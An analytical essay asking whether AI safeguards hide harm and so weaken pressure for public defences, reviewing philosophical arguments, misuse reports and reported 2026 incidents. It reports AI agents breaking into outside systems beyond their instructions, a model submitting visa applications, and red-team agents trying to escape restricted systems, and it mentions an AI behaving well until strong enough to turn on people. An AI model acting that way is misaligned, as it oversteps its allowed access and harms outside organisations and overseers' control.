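Safeguards could weaken the case for public defences if voters and officials pay to prevent a harm only after they have seen it. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens with AI. Philosophers have examined the worry in the most detail, but they were asking what might lead governments to ban dangerous AI research, and a ban would be much harder to achieve than patched software or DNA screening. The worry is more serious for biological misuse than for hacking, and developers could reduce it by publishing what their safeguards stop.

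### The Crucial Scenario

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider how humanity might survive the arrival of extremely powerful AI. One way is for governments to ban research that makes AI systems more capable, but this would be difficult because many people do not think AI threatens humanity, and no company or country wants to stop while its rivals carry on. A serious accident might convince doubters and give rival governments something definite to agree on, such as a ban on the capability that caused the accident.

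In what they call the Crucial Scenario, an AI system in 2030 is able to destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody acts to stop AI from becoming more capable. By 2040 developers have built a system that can get around the 2030 technology, and it destroys humanity. Without the safety technology, the first AI would have destroyed the city, but the shock might have led to a ban in time.

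Cappelen and colleagues call much of today's AI safety work accident prevention, because it aims to make serious accidents less likely. They want researchers to also consider accident leveraging, or working to ensure that an accident or near-accident leads to a ban. For example, a campaigner could have a draft treaty ready and hold the whole industry responsible instead of one careless company.

Few accidents would be effective warnings. Small accidents are likely but change few minds. An accident large enough to convince everybody is unlikely, and it might leave too few survivors to benefit from the lesson. People would also have to agree that AI caused the accident and that the developer could not have avoided it with a small adjustment.

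The historical evidence is mixed. Cappelen and colleagues cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and say that nobody built an American nuclear plant from scratch afterwards. But utilities had already begun cancelling reactors because of rising costs, and two new reactors have since opened at an existing plant in Georgia. Cappelen and colleagues also acknowledge that air pollution kills roughly 7 million people a year and cars more than a million, yet governments have not banned cars or polluting devices in general.

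Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne do not conclude that people should let accidents happen. Preventing a particular accident may hardly affect the chance of a ban, and it spares the victims. In a December 2025 reply to critics, they add that leveraging does not support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. This is hard to reconcile with their original paper, which suggests that supporters of leveraging may have reason to prefer rules that make developers pay for accidents over rules that require a licence before release, because liability rules are less likely to prevent accidents. Someone who chooses a rule for that reason is counting on some accidents happening.

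### The doomed rock climber

An earlier argument goes further. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling eventually. Without the chalk she breaks a few bones, and with it she may die. They apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises:

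1. A safety failure will certainly happen. They suggest counting any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

If all four are true, people should not make AI safer. Suppose a safety measure cuts the yearly chance of a failure from 50 percent to 10 percent. The average wait for the first failure then rises from two years to ten, and by then the failing system is far more powerful.

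Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present this as a puzzle and discuss several possible solutions. One is the optimistic view that failure isn't certain, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. They reply that every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment, and that preventing all serious harm takes much more precision than causing some. Even if safety and danger grew equally fast on average, danger would sometimes be ahead, and one such period could be enough for a disaster.

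Other people accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage, as a net under the climber would. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne call this mitigation. They object that mitigation also depends on fallible people, that it might delay the failure until AI is more powerful, and that nobody can undo a death. They are more positive about measures that both prevent failures and limit the damage, like handles fixed to the rock that the climber can hold on the way up and grab on the way down. Such measures could be worth having even if she ended up falling from higher up.

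A third group, the holists, look beyond the first failure. Some hope that people would learn from a bad failure, or think that the benefits of AI outweigh even a catastrophe. Others say that if worse harm is coming anyway, people should still prevent what they can. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it is obviously right, even though it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne agree about the village but reply that an AI catastrophe is not inevitable in the same way. Losing the village might also have led the town to protect itself.

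The argument's weakest point is that it judges a safety measure only by how bad the first failure would be, giving no credit for the smaller disasters the measure prevents. It also relies heavily on failure being certain. If the climber has a fair chance of reaching the top, the chalk may save her life. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *ai safety a climb to armageddon* objected that the paper seems to overlook pausing AI development, which the commenter considers the main safety proposal. In the climbing story, a pause would mean persuading the climber to come down.

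Public defences such as disease surveillance can limit harm without helping a developer build a more powerful model. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne say they do not object to ordinary mitigation, such as antiviral drugs against a virus that an AI system is about to spread, unless it encourages faster AI development. Their argument therefore gives little reason to neglect public defences. If anything, it gives reason to worry about developers relying on safeguards while nobody builds defences outside the companies.

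### Applying the argument to public defences

Neither paper asks whether safeguards make governments slower to build public defences. An argument that they do, and that this makes safeguards harmful overall, would need four premises of its own:

1. Visible harm is what drives people to build public defences.
2. Safeguards reduce the harm that people see.
3. The dangerous capability later spreads to models without effective safeguards.
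4. The damage done because defences are missing is greater than the harm the safeguards prevented.

Building defences takes much less agreement than imposing a ban. A single country can pay for disease surveillance, and a single company can patch its software, without persuading anyone that AI could destroy humanity. A smaller accident might therefore be enough to prompt action. An accident may not even be necessary, since a determined health minister with a budget can achieve a lot.

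### Does visible harm lead to defences?

Visible harm has often led to better defences. South Korea reformed its testing after MERS, and the Dutch built their large sea barriers after the flood of 1953. But Canada had a serious SARS outbreak and still let its masks expire, and funding for coronavirus vaccines collapsed within five years of COVID-19. People have also prepared without seeing much harm first. Companies fixed the Y2K bug in most of their important systems before 2000, and Project Glasswing began because Anthropic had demonstrated a model's capability, before any known attack using that model.

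*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, argues that a warning shot would not by itself slow the race to build AI as capable as people. In its model the winner takes nearly everything, so a developer has almost nothing to gain by letting a rival win, even if it now expects a worse disaster. A warning shot could even speed up the race if each developer thinks its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's. The exception is a warning shot severe enough to make governments impose liability or force the winner to share its gains.

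This is a good reason to doubt that an accident would restrain AI companies, but it has little bearing on public defences. A hospital or water company is not racing to build AI, so after an attack on a similar organisation it can improve its own security without falling behind anyone.

Accidents are also hard to interpret. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, point out that if an AI system killed a few people, companies that profit from it might blame the deaths on a technical fault that they could fix. If someone used AI to help make a virus, the virus itself might show no sign of it. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. The best evidence might be the attacker's conversations with a model, but a careful attacker could spread the work over several accounts or run an open-weight model privately.

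If nobody could show that AI was involved, it would be a serious setback for someone who wants a ban. It would matter less for most public defences, because a pandemic gives governments a reason to buy masks and fund vaccines whatever caused it. DNA screening is an exception, since a legislator who thinks a virus came from a bat has no new reason to make suppliers check their orders.

Supporters of a ban also fear that governments would respond to a disaster by strengthening society against AI, perhaps with more AI, while development continued. After a large cyberattack, a government might buy AI tools to find weaknesses in its networks. This would disappoint campaigners for a ban, but it is the response that public defences need, and it could leave the country better protected.

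### How much harm do safeguards hide?

Some harm from AI remains visible despite safeguards. Criminals already use AI for fraud, fake images and hacking, and the victims know that something has happened to them. Developers have been strictest about limiting help with biological weapons, where one successful attack could kill a very large number of people. The public therefore sees many small harms but, so far, none of the worst ones.

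Small harms mostly draw attention to the defences that would have stopped them, though they could also remind people of the wider danger, as small floods do in a town without levees. If a pensioner loses her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice, her bank may become more careful, but nobody gains a reason to screen DNA orders. Safeguards are therefore most likely to reduce the pressure for public defences when the danger is biological misuse.

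Even there, it is unclear how much harm the safeguards are preventing. The absence of a known attack could mean that they work, that very few people try, or that making a weapon is difficult in ways no chatbot can help with. If almost nobody is trying, the safeguards are keeping little harm out of sight. The slow progress of American rules on DNA screening is consistent with the worry that safeguards weaken the case for public defences, but officials had other reasons for the delay, and screening was voluntary long before AI safeguards existed.

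How long a safeguard lasts also matters. If a capability spreads to open-weight models within months, as hacking skills have tended to, safeguards hide the harm only briefly, and people have little time to lose interest. If the spread takes decades, the safeguards protect people for that long. The argument is strongest when people have several quiet years to lose interest and then the capability spreads suddenly.

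In the Crucial Scenario, nothing alarming enough to prompt action happens between 2030, when AI can destroy a city, and 2040, when it can destroy humanity. This is possible, but other developers would probably build systems similar to the 2030 one within a few years, and some would have worse safeguards. Some warning of misuse by people seems likely, because clumsy attackers outnumber skilled ones and usually get caught or fail.

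Sterri and Skjelbred consider a different danger, that the AI system itself turns against people. Such a system might behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed, so there might be no warning shot. Waiting for an accident would then achieve nothing, with or without safeguards.

### Weighing lost pressure against lives saved

Even if safeguards reduce the pressure for public defences, they could still be worth having. Suppose, using invented numbers, there is a 10 percent chance that an attacker with an unprotected model releases a disease some years from now. The disease would kill 1 million people without public defences and 200,000 with them. Having good defences ready would save 80,000 lives on average.

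Suppose also that safeguards are preventing smaller attacks today, each of which would kill 1,000 people. The first to succeed would frighten governments and raise the chance of good defences by 10 percentage points. Later ones would add little, because people would already be frightened. If developers instead kept their safeguards and published accounts of the attempts they blocked, the chance would rise by 5 points.

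| What happens | Deaths now | Rise in the chance of good defences | Later deaths avoided, on average | Lives saved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards, attempts kept secret | 0 | 0 points | 0 | 0 |
| Safeguards, attempts published | 0 | 5 points | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| No safeguards, one attack | 1,000 | 10 points | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| No safeguards, ten attacks | 10,000 | 12 points | 9,600 | −400 |

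On these numbers, a single attack would save more lives than it took, so the worry is not absurd. The later disaster is so large that an attack that killed 1,000 people would break even if it raised the chance of good defences by only 1.25 percentage points. If the later disaster would instead kill 10,000 people without defences and 2,000 with them, good defences would save only 800 lives on average, and an early attack that killed 1,000 people could not save more lives than it took.

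But nobody can remove safeguards for just one attack. With ten attacks, the deaths they cause outweigh the benefit, even though the later disaster is so large. Publishing blocked attempts then does much better, although it is only half as persuasive as a real attack. The result depends heavily on how many attacks the safeguards are stopping, which developers know more about than anyone else.

An attack could also do harm that the table leaves out. It might show other attackers what works, or lead a frightened government to spend its money on the wrong defence. A government could instead fund DNA screening now, which would raise the chance of good defences without an attack.

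### The ethics of letting harm happen

Many people would refuse to let an attack happen even if allowing it would save more lives overall. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm much more likely for the sake of a long-term goal that might never be achieved or might turn out to be unnecessary. They add that anyone who has done nothing to prevent an accident will struggle to argue convincingly from it afterwards. A developer that dropped its safeguards and then called for better public defences would have this problem.

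Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, imagines a regulator who enforces safety rules loosely because they believe only an accident will create enough support for a ban. The regulator intends the victims to die so that other people benefit, and so uses them as a mere means. On some moral views this is wrong even if it saves more lives. A regulator who enforced the rules loosely to help the economy grow would not use anyone this way, but would then rely on luck for an accident of the right size.

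Sterri and Skjelbred propose turning anger about jobs lost to AI into support for a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that this would work, because labour unrest has usually delayed automation without ending it, and unrest in one country puts little pressure on the government of another. The proposal would also do little for public defences, since office workers who lose their jobs have no particular reason to demand disease surveillance.

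These objections apply to removing or weakening safeguards in the hope that people will learn from the resulting harm. They don't resolve the original worry, because a morally required safeguard can still make it harder to raise money for disease surveillance. If it does, developers and governments have to keep the danger visible in some other way.

### OpenAI's case for gradual public release

OpenAI has long argued that people adapt to AI by using it. In a February 2023 post about its plans for more advanced systems, it said a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks, and put regulation in place. If a company instead built better systems in secret for years and then released the best one, everyone would have to adapt at once.

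The history of OpenAI's text generators supports this. Few teachers noticed GPT-2, but schools began changing their rules within months of ChatGPT's release. Sterri and Skjelbred make a similar point about bans on using AI. If research continued for years under a ban, very capable systems would arrive suddenly when it ended, which would arguably be more dangerous than testing them gradually in the real world.

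Gradual release works best for mistakes that people can correct. A school that handles chatbots badly one year can change its policy the next, but people can't learn to handle engineered pandemics by going through a few small ones first. OpenAI also makes money from releasing its models, which is a reason to examine its argument carefully. In practice, the company combines release with safeguards, and it held back its voice-cloning model in 2024.

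Releasing a model with safeguards can let people see what it is capable of without suffering harm. A biologist who uses the model for ordinary laboratory work can judge how good its advice is, even if it refuses to discuss dangerous viruses. But most voters and ministers lack the expertise to do this, and a refusal gives them little idea of what the model could do without the safeguard.

### Reporting the attempts that safeguards stop

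Developers can prevent harm and still let people see that someone tried to cause it. In the near-miss experiments, people became more careful only if they learned how close the harm had come to happening, so a developer that says "our safeguards blocked the request" may just make people feel safer. It would be more useful to explain what the person was trying to do and how far they might have got using a model without safeguards.

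OpenAI and Anthropic already publish reports on misuse. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft described how hackers linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used OpenAI's models, and OpenAI closed their accounts. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. That November it described an attempt to break into about 30 organisations. It attributed the attempt to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work.

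These reports are good evidence that people try to misuse AI, and some of them describe attacks that partly succeeded. They are much less useful for judging how common the attempts are, because the company picks the cases, usually gives no total, and can't report misuse it failed to notice. Most of the cases involve hacking, fraud or propaganda, so the reports contain the least information about biological weapons, where the public has seen the least harm. Some security researchers also complained that the November report lacked the technical details other organisations would need to recognise the same attackers.

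Publishing only the number of refused requests would greatly exaggerate the threat, because many people who ask a model about dangerous viruses are students, novelists or scientists. To gauge the threat, someone would have to review a sample of the conversations and estimate how many came from people who meant harm and had some chance of causing it.

### Showing the danger through tests

A published test can reveal a dangerous capability before anyone misuses it. In 2025 researchers gave AI models and expert virologists difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of the virologists on questions matched to each expert's own field. Developers and government institutes publish similar results for hacking.

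Tests are limited because they show only what might happen. In a 2024 interview that Cappelen and colleagues quote, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that there was no emergency yet and that "we just have a line on a graph". A high score on a virology test does not prove that a novice could make a virus, since laboratory work takes practical skill and equipment.

Tests are more persuasive when they produce something that people can check and act on. Project Glasswing showed software companies flaws in their own products that they could then repair. No biological test could safely go as far, but researchers can test screening in a similar way. The MIT test of DNA suppliers made nobody ill, and it left each firm that had shipped the disguised flu fragments with a specific failure to fix.

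Vredenburgh suggests learning from bank stress tests, in which regulators calculate whether a bank could survive a severe shock. She is mainly concerned with dangers that build up slowly as more of society depends on AI. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks gradually reduced their reserves, but a bank in trouble could borrow from others, so its problems did not prompt stricter rules. Accidents may be too mild to serve as a warning until the whole system is close to collapse, but a stress test could find the weakness earlier.

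Stress tests have led to real defences. In 2009 American regulators tested 19 large banks against a deeper recession and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. This happened during a crisis that everyone could see, so it does not show that a test alone would have been enough. The regulators could also order the banks to act, whereas nobody has that power over a hospital that does badly in a voluntary exercise on AI-assisted hacking.

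### Who decides what to disclose?

People in aviation have reported near misses for half a century. In December 1974 the crew of an airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

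The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its staff remove names, send alerts about urgent hazards and put reports in a public database. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The system has received more than 2 million reports.

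AI developers usually decide what the public learns about the misuse they block. They have reasons to publish cases that make their safeguards look good and to withhold ones that make their products look dangerous. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report certain serious incidents to the state. But it mainly covers harm that has already happened and dangerous behaviour by the model itself, so a developer that blocks a request for help with a weapon usually doesn't have to report it.

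An independent body could collect reports of serious misuse attempts from every developer, check a sample and publish totals. It could give the details only to people who need them, such as DNA suppliers and health agencies, since a full account of a biological plot might help the next attacker. The body would depend on what developers detect, because people who misuse AI don't report themselves. It therefore couldn't fully copy aviation, where pilots report their own honest mistakes in return for protection. Developers worry more about bad publicity than fines, and a promise of confidentiality would reduce that risk. Combining several companies' figures could also help, because no single company would look worse for being honest.

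Even good reporting does not guarantee action. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, 85 of them especially close. The FAA had access to this information but restricted helicopter flights near the airport only after the crash. A register of blocked AI misuse could fail in the same way unless some agency has a duty to read it and the power to order repairs.

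## Did the AI incidents of 2026 lead to stronger defences?

In 2026 AI systems broke into computers outside the companies running those systems, and the public found out. The incidents provide a first, rough test of whether visible harm leads people to build public defences. By early December OpenAI had paused some of its training twice, and six companies had signed a voluntary agreement with the White House. The US government was also hiring for its main cybersecurity agency, but it had planned much of that hiring before the incidents and had not yet replaced the staff who left in 2025.

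### What became public

The best-known incident happened in July, when many of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) got into Hugging Face, a website where programmers share AI models and data. In September it emerged that OpenAI agents had also spent months probing government databases, including Australia's national healthcare system, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

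Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. Another Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

Nobody is known to have been killed or injured in these incidents, so they were closer to near misses than to disasters. All of them were also failures of computer security, which makes them a poor test of whether governments would prepare for biological misuse.

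### OpenAI's pauses

According to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August and moved resources into safety. It paused again in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

OpenAI's September pause in training lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI seems to have used the time to improve its security, so the short pause doesn't necessarily mean that concern was fading. The company had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted systems, repaired the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October.

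Outsiders can only partly check whether the incidents led to stronger defences. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that a review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

The September pause also led to a small improvement in public defences. OpenAI's agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a free data-compression tool that much of the web's software uses. Brotli's programmers had fixed the underlying error in February without knowing that it was a security risk, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them about the danger.

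### Oversight of developers

The US government's main responses to the incidents were voluntary or relied on existing law. The strongest reporting duties come from laws that the European Union, California and New York had passed before the incidents.

| Measure | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for the most advanced general-purpose models | Passed in 2024, with fines possible from August 2026 | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |
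| California's law on advanced AI | Signed in 2025, in force since January 2026 | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's law on advanced AI | Signed in 2025, in force from January 2027 | Fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Federal review of models before release | Ordered in June 2026 | Voluntary |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Voluntary |
| Federal Trade Commission investigation | Public since 30 September 2026 | Can compel testimony and documents under existing law |
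| Super Intelligence Force | Announced on 4 October 2026 | No new rules so far |
| Justice Department task force | Announced on 5 November 2026 | Coordinates enforcement of existing law |

In the one-page White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of following up. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the document sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and does not specify what auditors must test. President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

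AI Central claims that all six companies already had these four layers of control and had spent September asking for binding federal rules. The newsletter says the companies want regulation that smaller competitors can't afford, so it is not a neutral source. But if it is right about the existing controls, the accord changed very little.

The administration was arguably more willing to examine models before the incidents than after them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a June order that set up government reviews of advanced models before release, and says that in the autumn the White House "apparently went in the other direction". Both schemes are voluntary, so the practical difference may be small.

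The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has more power because it can force executives to testify. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) links growing pressure from federal agencies to the Hugging Face breach. But Axios reported that the FTC had started its investigation before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. The breach may have made the investigation more urgent without causing it.

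The Justice Department's task force mainly targets people who misuse AI, such as foreign spies and fraudsters. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force will also advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation".

### Who has to report an incident?

California requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law will allow 72 hours. The EU requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and an accompanying voluntary code gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

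These laws may not cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Most categories in California's definition of an incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. A break-in that hurts nobody counts only if the model also deceived its own developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's rules apply to models that companies put on the European market, and it is unclear how far they apply to a research model that nobody outside the company can use.

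A planned federal system could fill this gap. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that takes its name from Trump's preferred term for AI, adopted its charter on 15 October. One of its leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). This would cover many near misses.

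The group told companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but according to Stan its first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. Andrew Ferguson, one of its vice chairs, also chairs the FTC and is investigating several AI companies. AI companies may hesitate to report mistakes to a group that includes him, as American pilots once hesitated to report theirs to their regulator.

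### Staff and money for public defences

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends US government networks and warns states and utilities about attacks. It lost about a third of its staff after Trump took office in January 2025. On 25 November 2026 the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people in essential roles, expected more than 400 others in the coming months and had been exempted from the usual hiring limits, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*.

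This is the largest clearly quantified increase in public defences since the incidents, but it would not return CISA to its earlier size. Six days before the announcement, senators heard that the agency had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. If that figure already includes the first 200 recruits, another 400 would leave CISA about 600 people short of its January 2025 level. If not, the shortfall would be about 400. Both estimates assume that nobody else leaves.

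The incidents also probably did not cause most of the hiring. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA's acting director had announced a plan to hire about 300 people earlier in the year. In June Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said the shortage was about 600 people and might take a year to fill, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. The White House's two figures in November also add up to about 600. The incidents may have helped to remove the limits on hiring and speed up the plan, but the government had settled on roughly this number of hires before July.

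The 2027 budget request, however, would cut CISA's funding by $385 million and remove about 867 posts, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. Some of those posts may already be vacant, so the agency could hire people even as its total number of posts falls. But the cuts would also affect programmes that warn state governments and utilities about threats. CISA used such programmes in July to brief states about a threat to water systems.

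Michael LoSapio, Trump's nominee to run CISA, would not tell senators whether he would ask for more money. He said he first needed to find the gaps, and that spending more does not necessarily make anyone safer. Budgets are a poor measure of readiness, but CISA has lost a third of its staff and will struggle to do the same work.

Other measures are harder to date or price. EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* lists CI Fortify, a CISA initiative to help operators keep essential services running during a major disruption, and Gold Eagle, which coordinates the search for software flaws in critical infrastructure. Gold Eagle began in July, so officials had probably been planning it before the Hugging Face breach. Federal agencies must also now fix certain especially dangerous flaws within three days.

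Finding more flaws helps only if someone can fix them, and Project Glasswing already had a large backlog of unfixed flaws. Anthropic added its $35 million patching fund in August, after the Hugging Face breach. But the project had begun in April, so the fund is weak evidence that the incidents brought maintainers more help.

The Super Intelligence Force agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on biological threats as well as cybersecurity and control of AI models. The report could lead to funding later, but it does not replace the money for pandemic defences that the administration had cut or tried to cut since 2025. Incidents in which AI agents broke into computers gave officials little new reason to spend more on disease surveillance.

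### The outages of November

Between 12 and 17 November, a series of failures disrupted services that millions of Americans use. Microsoft's email stopped working for many customers, a network fault halted departures at every US airport, and payments at several banks were late. Officials mostly blamed faulty updates and old equipment and said they had no evidence of an attack, according to Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages*.

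The White House announced its hiring push eight days after the last of these failures, and it removed the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, while the outages were still in the news. The outages could plausibly explain the announcement's timing, perhaps better than break-ins that most people never noticed. The Hindustan Times also reported a $50 billion proposal to upgrade the aviation agency's equipment after the airport shutdown, though the administration had wanted to modernise air traffic control since 2025.

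Moira Bergin, who works for Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee, told a panel on 2 December that people had slept in airports for a weekend and that members of Congress felt pressure to respond. She says in MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act* that security spending is usually neglected because "it is hard to do a ribbon cutting next to some security licenses". She expects House Democrats, who won a majority in November, to try to reverse some of the cuts to federal agencies.

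Her account supports the idea that visible harm leads to defences, but the harm in this case was mostly accidental. It also suggests that whether defences follow depends heavily on who is harmed. Stranded passengers can complain to their representative, while a company may prefer to keep quiet about an AI agent entering its server.

Rushed defences can cause harm. Senator Mark Warner thought some of the outages came from hurried attempts to patch flaws that AI was exposing. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a repair it had begun installing in July. If more such failures follow, organisations may install patches more slowly, which would leave them open to attack for longer.

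The US government has no working body to investigate why so many systems failed at once. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined serious incidents and published its findings, has had no members since January 2025, according to *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026). In September, Senator Ed Markey proposed an independent board for cybersecurity and AI that could compel witnesses to appear. On 17 November, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced a bill for a similar board within CISA. Both proposals will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes them first.

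### Has public concern faded?

Polls in the autumn found widespread worry about AI. In an Associated Press–NORC survey, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep it under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In October, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

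These surveys can't show whether concern rose after July or has faded since, because they took place within a few weeks of each other and asked different questions. For example, 73 percent told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, while 33 percent in the October survey saw a high risk of human extinction. People can be concerned about a risk without thinking it is high, so the lower figure isn't evidence that concern fell.

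Worried voters do not necessarily give politicians a reason to build defences. Few people in the Associated Press–NORC survey thought either party was better at handling AI, so neither party could expect much credit. Trump has responded to AI's unpopularity partly by trying to change its name. He has ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead, and in November he said financial regulators would make the term compulsory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

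### Too soon, or the wrong kind of harm?

Five months is a short time for a government to change its spending. The 2027 budget request was written before the Hugging Face breach, so it can't reflect officials' reaction to it. South Korea more than doubled its infectious disease budget after MERS, but only in the following year. The 2028 request, due in early 2027, will be a fairer test, as will the Super Intelligence Force's report, due by mid-February if its 120 days began with the October meeting.

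The incidents may also have called for a remedy other than stronger public defences. The agents had gone beyond their instructions while the companies that built them were running them, and no criminals had tricked them into helping. It therefore made sense for officials to start with those companies. On this view, the emphasis on pauses and audits is not a sign of complacency.

But the agents could get into other organisations' systems only because those systems had weaknesses, which a criminal with a similar model could also exploit. Better security at a hospital would help against both agents and criminals. Helen Toner is less hopeful about such defences when an AI system escapes human control than when people misuse it, but better security would still have made some of these break-ins harder.

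The harm may have been too small and too remote from ordinary life to prompt a strong response. The Dutch built their sea barriers after the deadly flood of 1953, whereas the break-in at Hugging Face didn't affect most Americans. A weak response to a minor harm is therefore only slight evidence that a disaster wouldn't produce strong defences. It is better evidence that small AI incidents don't reliably lead governments to prepare for large ones.
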